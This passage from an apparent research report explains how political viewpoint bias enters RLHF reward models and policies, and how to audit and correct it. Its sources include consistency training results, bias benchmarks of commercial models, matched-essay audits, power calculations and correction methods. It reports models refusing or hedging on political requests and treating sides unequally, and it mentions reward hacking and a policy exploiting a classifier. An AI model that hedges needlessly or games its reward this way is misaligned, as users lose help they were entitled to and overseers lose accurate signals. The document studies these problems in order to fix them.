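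The same researchers also showed that gender bias passed from preference labels through their ordinary reward models to the policies trained with them. Each label recorded which of two jobs, one mostly done by women and the other mostly by men, was the better recommendation for a person. The researchers switched a growing share of the labels to the stereotypical choice and used the resulting reward models to select responses for training new policies. The more labels they switched, the more often the policies made stereotypical recommendations. The effect extended to film recommendations, which the training data did not cover.

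This is good evidence that biased choices can pass through a reward model into a policy and spread to other tasks. It does not show how large the effect would be for political essays, because every comparison in the experiment was between a stereotypical recommendation and the alternative, whereas ordinary preference data contain few direct comparisons between opposing political essays. Someone could repeat the experiment with matched essays for and against free buses, switching 5% of the labels, then 10%, and so on.

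### Training a model to be consistent

A reward can also reduce political slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) began with a test of 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In the test, a model has to describe each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong. Each request is worded five ways, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests.

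To measure Sentiment Consistency, GPT-5.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats on only one side or demanding more evidence from one side. To measure Helpfulness Consistency, it rated each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

A model can look fair on one of the two measures but not the other. One that hedges every answer can do well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, while one that argues whatever the user asks can do well on helpfulness and still use harsher rhetoric against one side.

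Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency measures average helpfulness across the two sides. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, and so does one that half-helps both. High scores still leave little room for unequal treatment. At 95%, the two sides' averages can differ by at most about ten points.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each measure, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The helpfulness prompts asked how good or bad a political position, policy or figure is, and the reward ran from −4 for a refusal or extreme hedging to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. The sentiment prompts simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. The judge compared each answer with two examples, one written with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness:

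| Answer | Balanced | Slightly slanted | Strongly slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuinely helpful | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Sits on the fence | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A helpful answer with a slight slant therefore gets a higher reward than a balanced one that avoids the question. This counters the incentive to hedge that rewarding balance alone would create.

Training raised both scores well above those of the leading commercial models Phan and colleagues tested:

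| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

The improvement also held under three judges other than GPT-5.5. The trained model's Sentiment Consistency was between 45% and 60%, and its average of the two measures was the highest under every judge. However, the training and evaluation judges used the same list of rhetorical techniques, so the model may have partly learned to satisfy that list. Results on a different test partly address this concern. On paired political requests that Anthropic published, Qwen's even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

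The meaning of "balanced" is harder to settle. The judge uses the midpoint between the two slanted examples as its standard, so any asymmetry between them carries over to the trained model. In practice, when Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write the examples, the left and right versions differed only faintly or not at all in 55% of pairs. They chose Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, which produced usable pairs 98% of the time.

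The test pairs are also not matched for merit. For example, an honest writer would not write mirror-image essays about Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, or about empathy and logic. A perfect score may therefore be undesirable, but that hardly explains a score as low as 21%.

In the experiment, training on only about 1,000 prompts was enough to change a model's political behaviour substantially, even on requests quite unlike the training prompts. A reward tilted towards one side could presumably do the same in the other direction.

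### Slant in models people use

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics worded five ways each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A language model graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), based on personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that dismissed or inflamed the user's view, and unjustified refusals. At worst, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

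OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of those could be biased. The test also counts one-sided coverage as bias only if the user did not ask for one side, so this part of the test is little help in judging whether ChatGPT writes equally good persuasive essays for both sides.

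Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, including requests for persuasive essays, and graded whether each model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison is not quite even because the Claude, Grok and Llama models had their usual system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while Gemini and GPT-5 had none.

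Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This agreement makes the results more repeatable but can't rule out a bias that the two models share. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports one difference between them: GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response was neutral and pleasant but did not do what the user had asked. The gap between the graders was widest for Llama 4. A penalty that grows with advocacy would produce neutral responses that don't do the task, so a lenient grader could miss the penalty's main symptom.

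Newer results for Claude are similar. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of one another on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the requests, the lowest rate of the three. All three were more even-handed when they reasoned at length before answering.

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public test on 2026 models from several companies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. The three higher-scoring models had Sentiment Consistency scores of only about 40%. They usually help both sides, but a judge that compares wording closely still detects differences in how they do it.

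Models have not steadily improved. On the test by Phan and colleagues, the average of the two measures was 65% for GPT-5, 43% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for GPT-5.5.

Users' impressions are another kind of evidence. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by those of xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

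The parties agreed, so the result is unlikely to reflect only conservative raters' distrust of AI companies. But perceived slant differs from a viewpoint effect. A model may sound left-leaning because it took a position on a question, or because the evidence favours that position, and it might still write an equally good essay for the other side on request. Hall acknowledges that users may not see an accurate answer as neutral and may find an inaccurate one neutral.

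### Why slant does not identify the reward model

It is tempting to read a left-leaning answer as the product of a left-leaning reward model. The formula for the trained policy shows why this does not follow:

final log odds = starting log odds + reward gap / β

An observer of the finished model sees only the left-hand side. Suppose the finished model argues for free buses 88% of the time, and β is 0.1. The starting model may have been evenly split, and the reward model may have scored essays for free buses 0.2 higher. Or the starting model may already have argued for free buses 88% of the time, and the reward model may have scored both sides equally. If the starting model argued for them 95% of the time, the reward model must have scored the opposing essays about 0.09 higher, and training reduced the slant.

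The starting slant can come from several stages of development. Pretraining gives language models different values before any annotator is involved, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers that may lean one way. Phan and colleagues cite work by Potter and co-authors, who found that 18 language models preferred Biden to Trump, and more strongly after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. That comparison suggests that the later stages of training together strengthened the preference, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward model.

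Developers also use more than one reward. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude with rewards for matching written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. Little of a preference model's slant might remain after such training, but a badly worded trait might also create a slant that no annotator expressed.

Instructions can change a model's slant without further training. In the Stanford study, users found models' answers less biased and higher in quality when the models were prompted to be neutral. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published system prompt, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64% to 52%. The wording became more balanced but the answers became less helpful, so the prompt would have looked like a clear success if only balance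 had been measured.

Even a clear case of unequal treatment has several possible explanations. In one example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a long and harsh critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, offering instead a more careful critique of particular doctrines and practices. The cause could have been a reward model that penalises strong criticism of Islam, a safety rule about hostility towards religious minorities, or a pattern in the pretraining text.

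A researcher with access to both the starting model and the trained one can rearrange the formula to estimate the reward gap as β times the change in log odds. This assumes that training reached its optimum and that only the reward changed the model. Public base and chat versions rarely meet these conditions, because supervised fine-tuning usually comes between them. The developer can do better by saving the model just before reinforcement learning and using its own reward model to score that model's essays on both sides of an issue. If the gap in scores matches the change in the policy's behaviour, and the change disappears when the developer repeats the training with the gap removed, the reward model is the likely cause.

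## How to audit and correct a reward model for viewpoint effects

An auditor cannot tell from a reward model's scores alone whether it penalizes a viewpoint or the essays expressing that viewpoint are actually worse, so an audit needs essays whose quality people have judged independently. Nobody seems to have published such an audit with full essays, but most of its parts already exist in examination scoring and in tests for other biases.

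### Preparing the essays

The auditor first chooses disputes about values in which both sides can accept the same facts. In a dispute over free fares, for example, both sides can agree on the cost and the effect on ridership. The left should make the proposal in some disputes and the right in others, so that the reward model's preference for proposals is not mistaken for a political preference.

Each dispute needs essays on both sides at several levels of quality, such as a 3, a 4 and a 5 on a six-point scale. An auditor can start with a strong essay on each side and weaken both in the same way, for example by replacing a worked budget with an anecdote. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model for similar editing, making an answer better or worse on one attribute while trying to keep the others constant. At each level, some essays should argue firmly and others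 should concede points. An editor then evens out length and tone.

A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of free buses rates the essays without knowing their intended levels. The auditor should use the ratings to confirm that the levels differ and that the two sides' essays are equal at each level. The auditor should also examine each camp's ratings separately, because the panel's average is fair only if the two camps are equally partisan. Raters with no opinion on free buses can help test this, as can criteria anyone can check, such as whether an essay answers the main objection.

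An audit cannot be more precise than its panel. If the panel's estimate of the average quality gap has a standard error of 0.05 quality levels, and the estimate of the gap in rewards has the same standard error, the estimated viewpoint effect has a standard error of 0.07. The auditor also needs new raters for the final check, because some pairs looked equal to the first raters only by chance. Their ratings will show how large the remaining differences are.

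### Scoring them and estimating the effect

The reward model should score both sides' essays under the same neutral prompt, such as a request to discuss whether the city should make its buses free, because the prompt alone can change the score. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used reward model gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt referred to someone white or male.

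The auditor should also vary the user's apparent views, as in a test for sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that a cue suggesting a conservative user reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats' views by 28 to 62 percentage points in six language models. A progressive cue shifted answers the other way by about an eighth as much. The models were answering questions, not scoring essays, but a reward model could respond to the same cues.

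Suppose the average rewards under the neutral prompt are:

| Quality level | Essays for free buses | Essays against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A regression can summarise the table:

r = a + b(q − 4) + λv + γ(q − 4)v + error

Here r is the reward, q is the quality level, and v is ½ for essays in favour and −½ for essays against. The average reward at level 4 is a; if there were more than one dispute, each would have its own a. Each additional level of quality adds b, or 0.9 points. The viewpoint effect is λ, or 0.3 points, at level 4 and grows by γ, or 0.2 points, with each level.

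Dividing λ by b gives the effect as a fraction of a quality level, in this case a third. This fraction is easier to interpret than a reward because it stays the same if a developer multiplies every reward by ten. At level 5, the effect grows to more than half a level. This matters because training pushes the policy towards the best essays, where the penalty is largest.

A similar comparison shows whether the penalty grows with the strength of advocacy. Suppose that, at equal quality, qualified essays score 2.0 on either side, while firm essays score 2.2 in favour and 1.6 against. Firmness then raises the score by 0.2 points for essays in favour and lowers it by 0.4 for essays against. This kind of penalty trains a policy to hedge, and comparing only the qualified essays would miss it, since they score the same on both sides.

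### How many pairs

The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use the same multiple to calculate the smallest effects their tests could detect.

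With n pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. To detect a mean difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the auditor needs

n = (2.8 / 0.1)² = 784 pairs

That means 1,568 essays, and if six panel members rate each one, about 9,400 ratings.

The standard deviation here is that of the paired differences, so matching the essays closely reduces the number of pairs needed. If the two essays' scores correlate at 0.5, the differences vary as much as the scores. At a correlation of 0.8 the differences vary less, and 314 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations of the scores.

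However, pairs about the same dispute are not independent. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how language models treat countries in political conflicts, handles a similar problem by resampling whole scenario templates instead of single pairs when it calculates margins of error. Suppose 784 pairs cover 28 disputes, with 28 pairs each, and a tenth of the variance in the differences is between disputes. For conclusions about disputes in general, those pairs provide only as much information as about 212 independent pairs, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.1 to 0.19 standard deviations. Adding new disputes therefore helps much more than adding pairs about the same disputes.

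Opposite effects can cancel in an average, so the auditor should also report each dispute separately. With 30 pairs per dispute, though, the audit can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an audit of 50 pairs finds a mean difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.43, so the result is not significant but is still compatible with a large viewpoint effect. A developer who wanted to pass the audit could make a nonsignificant result more likely by testing fewer pairs.

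In an equivalence test, the auditor presumes that the viewpoint effect is too large unless there is evidence that it is small. The auditor sets a margin before the test, such as 0.1 standard deviations, and the reward model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. (This interval corresponds to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) With 784 pairs and a mean difference of 0.02, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so the model passes. With 50 pairs, it could not pass whatever the mean difference was, because the interval would be wider than the whole range from −0.1 to 0.1. A model with no viewpoint effect needs about 857 pairs for an 80% chance of passing.

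The auditor has to choose the equivalence margin in advance. Zhang and Yang derived the bounds for their null results from the data, so they report only which effects the data exclude and do not claim equivalence.

The margin for a viewpoint effect should depend on how hard the developer will optimize. By the formula for the trained policy, even a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would turn an even split between viewpoints into about 57–43 if training raised the average reward by three standard deviations.

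### Anchor essays and drift

Scoring programs rescore old essays to check whether their standards have shifted. Similarly, before using a new version of a reward model, a developer can have it score a fixed set of anchor essays, balanced by viewpoint and quality. If the developer keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains, each reward model checkpoint should score the anchor essays too. A frozen reward model's scores for these essays cannot change, so the developer should instead have it score new essays written by each policy checkpoint.

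Zhang and Yang show why the average score is a poor summary of how a new version of a judge differs from the old one. They had old and new versions of three LLM judges score machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen was mainly more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was stricter than its predecessor by 0.80 standard deviations on weak proposals but more lenient by 0.43 on strong ones. The new Mistral gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, although its written comments were specific to each one.

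Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to the new judge, with a different remedy for each problem it finds. If the scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the judge. If the ranking of proposals has changed by more than the judge's ordinary noise, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old version. Recalibration is enough only if the whole scale has shifted. The thresholds gave sensible diagnoses on two later version changes, but Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of their data, and two cases are a small test.

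Shifting every reward by the same amount is harmless because the shift cancels when essays are compared, but a new viewpoint effect changes their order by putting essays on one side below equally good essays on the other. The Mistral case is a particular warning for viewpoint audits, because a judge that gives nearly every essay the same score has almost no gap between the sides and would pass an equivalence test. An auditor would catch this by also reporting how much the score rises with each level of quality, which would have fallen to almost zero.

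Repeatedly checking the anchors with an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a monitor that ran such a test at the 5% level after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money. If the judge has not changed, the expected winnings are zero, and the chance of ever holding 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the results are checked. The method detected a real version change in all 60 runs. To monitor viewpoint effects, the bets would be that the difference between the two sides' anchor scores has changed. As with the 20-essay monitor for LLM judges, a small anchor set will catch only large changes in that difference.

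Li's reasoning also helps a developer find the cause of a problem. The anchor essays never change, so their scores can move only if the judge changes. If the policy's essays become more one-sided while the anchor gap stays the same, the developer should look for the cause in the training, not in a new version of the judge.

### Checking the annotators

A reward model can learn a viewpoint effect from its annotators, so the checks that essay-scoring programs use on raters apply to annotators too. Agreement rates are not an adequate check because, as the Center for Assessment points out, they cannot establish how much inaccuracy the ratings contain or what type it is.

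Validity items are more informative if the viewpoint of the better essay varies. The developer adds pairs of political essays with a known difference in quality to the annotators' ordinary comparisons. The better essay supports free buses in half of these pairs and opposes them in the other half. An annotator who picks the better essay 90% of the time when it supports free buses and 70% when it opposes them has a viewpoint effect. Detecting that difference in one person takes about 59 pairs of each kind. If one comparison in 20 is a validity item, the annotator has to make about 2,360 comparisons, so smaller projects will have to pool annotators who share an opinion.

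The developer can also repeat similar items early and late in a session, because a person who scores fairly at first may not do so throughout. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for changes in an annotator's state that affect their labels.

For political comparisons, a developer should pair annotators who disagree about the issue, whereas examination programs that use double scoring look for raters who agree. Suppose an essay against free buses is better than one in favour by 1 logit, and each annotator penalises the essay they disagree with by 0.4 logits. The supporter of free buses picks the better essay 65% of the time and the opponent picks it 80% of the time, for an average of 72%. Two unbiased annotators would pick it 73% of the time. If the two annotators are equally partisan, pairing them removes nearly all the bias and keeps the information about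 quality.

If two annotators each prefer the essay from their own side, the developer can record a tie. Sending the pair to a third annotator, as an examination program might, would let that person's opinion decide. Double-labelling adds little work if developers limit it to political comparisons. About 8% of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content, so labelling those twice would have added roughly 8% to the work.

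### Where the analogy with examinations fails

A policy can try thousands of essays and shift toward those that score higher, which an exam candidate cannot do. It can therefore produce kinds of essay that no anchor set contains, and a reward model that scores the anchors fairly may score these essays unfairly.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated the problem using a correction for length. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and deducted points for every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the Llama model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the deduction left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

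The deduction was fixed rather than fitted to the reward model's actual length bias, so a better-fitted correction might have done less damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no measurement on a fixed set of texts can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere or goes too far, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text. They describe four starting policies that look identical on the audit set but have different outcomes after training.

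The same could happen with viewpoint. Suppose a reward model penalises essays against free buses and also rewards confident prose, and the policy writes more confidently when it argues for free buses. With the penalty removed, the reward for confidence remains, and the policy may still drift towards supporting free buses. Anchor essays that an editor has matched for tone would not reveal this.

A developer therefore has to test the policy's own output. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to select the best of several responses, or for a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. To test for viewpoint effects, the developer would also measure the share of essays on each side and have a balanced panel rate their quality and firmness. Even a full test covers only the side effects that someone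 thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

The analogy between essay raters and reward models also fails in smaller ways. An examination spreads essays over many raters, so one person's bias affects a small share of candidates, while a single reward model may score every response in a training run. A supervisor can discuss an essay with a rater, but a developer who changes a reward model to fix one fault may alter its scores on everything else. If developers adjust a reward model until it passes on a set of anchor essays, they need a new set to find out whether it is fair.

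### Four kinds of correction

A developer who finds a viewpoint effect can adjust the annotators' labels, add matched pairs to the training data, subtract an estimated offset from the scores, or change the reward model's internal representation of a text. The four differ in what they can reach:

| Correction | Needs retraining | Reaches bias from pretraining | Handles a penalty that grows with firmness |
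|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust labels | Yes | No | Only if the adjustment also grows |
| Add matched pairs | Yes | Yes, with enough pairs | Yes, if the pairs vary in firmness |
| Subtract an offset | No | Yes | No |
| Change the representation | Not always | Yes | Possibly |

Almost none of the evidence concerns viewpoint. The closest attempt at counterfactual training seems to be Mathew and Harshit's *Counterfactual Reward Model Training for Bias Mitigation in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One part of their score is meant to separate political framing from topic. Their main result is 89% accuracy at detecting fake news, which does not show whether equally good essays on opposite sides of an issue get equal scores. Phan and colleagues used consistency training to target political slant, but they changed the policy, not the reward model.

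### Adjusting labels

Correcting for annotators' severity does not help a reward model rank responses. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimated how each of 1,394 annotators in the PRISM dataset used a 100-point scale, and pulled the less certain estimates towards the average. This reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.6%. But the reward model ranked 68.3% of comparisons correctly with or without the correction, because stretching or shifting one person's scale does not change which response that person prefers.

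A useful correction has to include the position. The developer could fit the reward model with an extra term for each annotator:

log odds of preferring a to b = r_a − r_b − λ_j

Here only essay a takes the position that annotator j penalises, and λ_j is the size of the penalty. After training, the developer drops the λ terms and keeps r. The extra terms add little computation, but the developer still needs matched pairs to distinguish a penalty that all annotators share from a difference in quality.

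*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a simpler approach by giving less weight to a comparison if the chosen response looks biased. The researchers tested this on simulated annotators. With political essays, the method could easily discard good evidence. An annotator may choose the essay supporting a policy because the opposing essay misstates the budget. Giving that choice less weight because of the essay's position would also reduce the deserved penalty for the error.

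Better labels also don't change what the reward model learned in pretraining. Christian and colleagues found different values in reward models trained on identical preference data, so a viewpoint effect could remain even if the annotation were perfectly fair.

### Adding matched pairs

Adding training examples that teach a reward model to ignore a feature has worked best against other biases. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman" in front of responses. One reward model preferred the response with that statement to the same response without it in almost 99% of cases. When the researchers added copies of the training data with randomly assigned statements, the statements had much less effect on which answer the model ranked higher, and overall accuracy barely fell. Training on statements about race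 also somewhat reduced the effect of statements about gender.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports similar success with five style biases, including jargon and vagueness. The researchers rewrote rejected responses to add the unwanted feature and trained the reward model to keep preferring the originally chosen response.

For viewpoint, a developer could label two equally good essays on opposite sides as a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses tie labels to teach reward models to ignore irrelevant features. If d is the difference between the two rewards, the training loss for a tie is

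−½ log P(d) − ½ log P(−d), where P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is smallest when d is zero. Training only on ties could teach the model to give every political essay the same score, so the data should also include pairs in which the better essay wins, with each side winning equally often.

These pairs are expensive because people have to write and rate the opposing essays, whereas Kumar and colleagues could add a sentence automatically and assume that it did not affect quality. It is unclear how many pairs a developer would need. Christian and colleagues' figure of roughly 100,000 is for ordinary preference pairs, and fewer may be enough if they target a single bias.

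The main danger to accuracy is labelling two essays as tied when one is better. If the panel misses that one essay has better evidence, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore evidence. On a factual question, such as whether the climate is warming, tie labels would train it to treat a false conclusion as equal to a true one. Demir and colleagues faced a similar problem with race and gender, which matter to some medical questions but not to most other requests. They labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the difference in race or gender was relevant, and trained for equal treatment only where it was irrelevant. A developer working on viewpoint would need a similar policy for separating disputes about values from disputes about facts.

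Another approach builds fairness into the training objective. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) penalised a reward model for predicting human choices better for some demographic groups than for others. With one small model, a measure of stereotyping on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Applied to viewpoint, the rule would require the model to identify the essay annotators preferred equally often on each side of an issue. But the rule treats the annotators' choices as correct, so it would not remove a bias they share.

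### Subtracting an offset

This correction takes the least work, because the audit has already estimated the gap and the developer only needs a classifier that identifies each response's position. In the example with three quality levels, the average gap is 0.3 points, so the developer adds 0.3 to the score of every essay against free buses. The remaining gaps are −0.2 at level 3, zero at level 4 and 0.2 at level 5. The reward model is now fair on average, but it favours weak essays against free buses and still penalises strong ones, which training selects for.

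A simple adjustment can fail to correct for a version change in an LLM judge. For both judges they could test, Zhang and Yang found that a straight line fitted from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much proposals' scores changed. An offset for each viewpoint also has no effect on how responses rank when the user has already chosen the side, because every response arguing that side gets the same offset.

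Lamparth and colleagues retested a length correction that fits a curve instead of a single number. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four leading reward models penalised length on a general chat test after the correction, and for three of them this penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length. Because a policy's responses compete with others for the same prompt, an offset for viewpoint should come from comparisons within prompts.

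The policy can also exploit the classifier. If essays classified as opposing free buses get a bonus, training may produce essays that the classifier labels as opposing but a reader would not. And if the opposing essays in the audit scored lower partly because they contained more errors, the bonus will partly cancel the penalty for any errors in later opposing essays.

### Changing the internal representation

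Fein and colleagues corrected reward models from the inside. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. To find the direction in h that corresponds to, say, verbosity, they averaged h over verbose answers, averaged it over concise ones and took the difference, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction, p, from every text:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

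If the score is a linear function of h, as is usual, this subtracts an offset that grows with how strongly a text shows the feature. It could therefore correct a penalty that grows with firmness better than a fixed offset would.

In a test of five reward models, the older one, DeBERTa, favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Adding a phrase of doubt to the correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also favoured answers in particular positions in a list.

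Removing a direction reduced the biases related to length and expressions of doubt. It also reduced position bias in three models. The method required little labelled data and no retraining. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 responses, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Chat responses improved with four of the five models.

Two biases were hard to correct. The reward models favored a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor a user's correct answer. The reward models also favored the style of particular language models, and this preference seemed too entangled with content for a simple fix.

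Fein and colleagues did not test viewpoint. They suspect that this method works poorly on abstract features, and a political position, like sycophancy, is more abstract than length. The direction for opposing free buses may also differ from the one for opposing gun control, in which case a developer would need a separate correction for every dispute. A developer could first test this by estimating the direction on some disputes and measuring the viewpoint effect on others.

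The method can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that stated high confidence. The correlation between the confidence a model preferred and the answer's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after it, depending on the correction. They showed statistically that the loss was below five percentage points, but that is a wide margin, since about five points separate the top five reward models on the leaderboard.

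Other researchers change the reward model's representation during training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty whenever the representations of two groups of responses, such as short and long ones, are distributed differently. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests a related method by adding "Yes, you are right" to many of the training responses. In that test, the method handled flattering wrong answers better than ordinary training did, but a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than a position argued over several paragraphs.

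Taken to its limit, this approach would harm essay scoring. A reward model that could not represent which side an essay takes could not assess whether the essay did what the user asked, or whether its evidence supported its conclusion. The aim should be to give equally good essays equal scores while still letting the model use an essay's position to make these assessments.

### Checking that accuracy survives

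A correction can remove deserved penalties along with undeserved ones, so the developer should also rescore matched essays with equally serious errors planted on each side. Suppose the original reward model deducts 0.8 points for the error on either side. If the corrected model still deducts 0.8 from essays in favour of free buses but only 0.3 from essays against them, the correction has closed the viewpoint gap partly by reducing the penalty for errors on one side.
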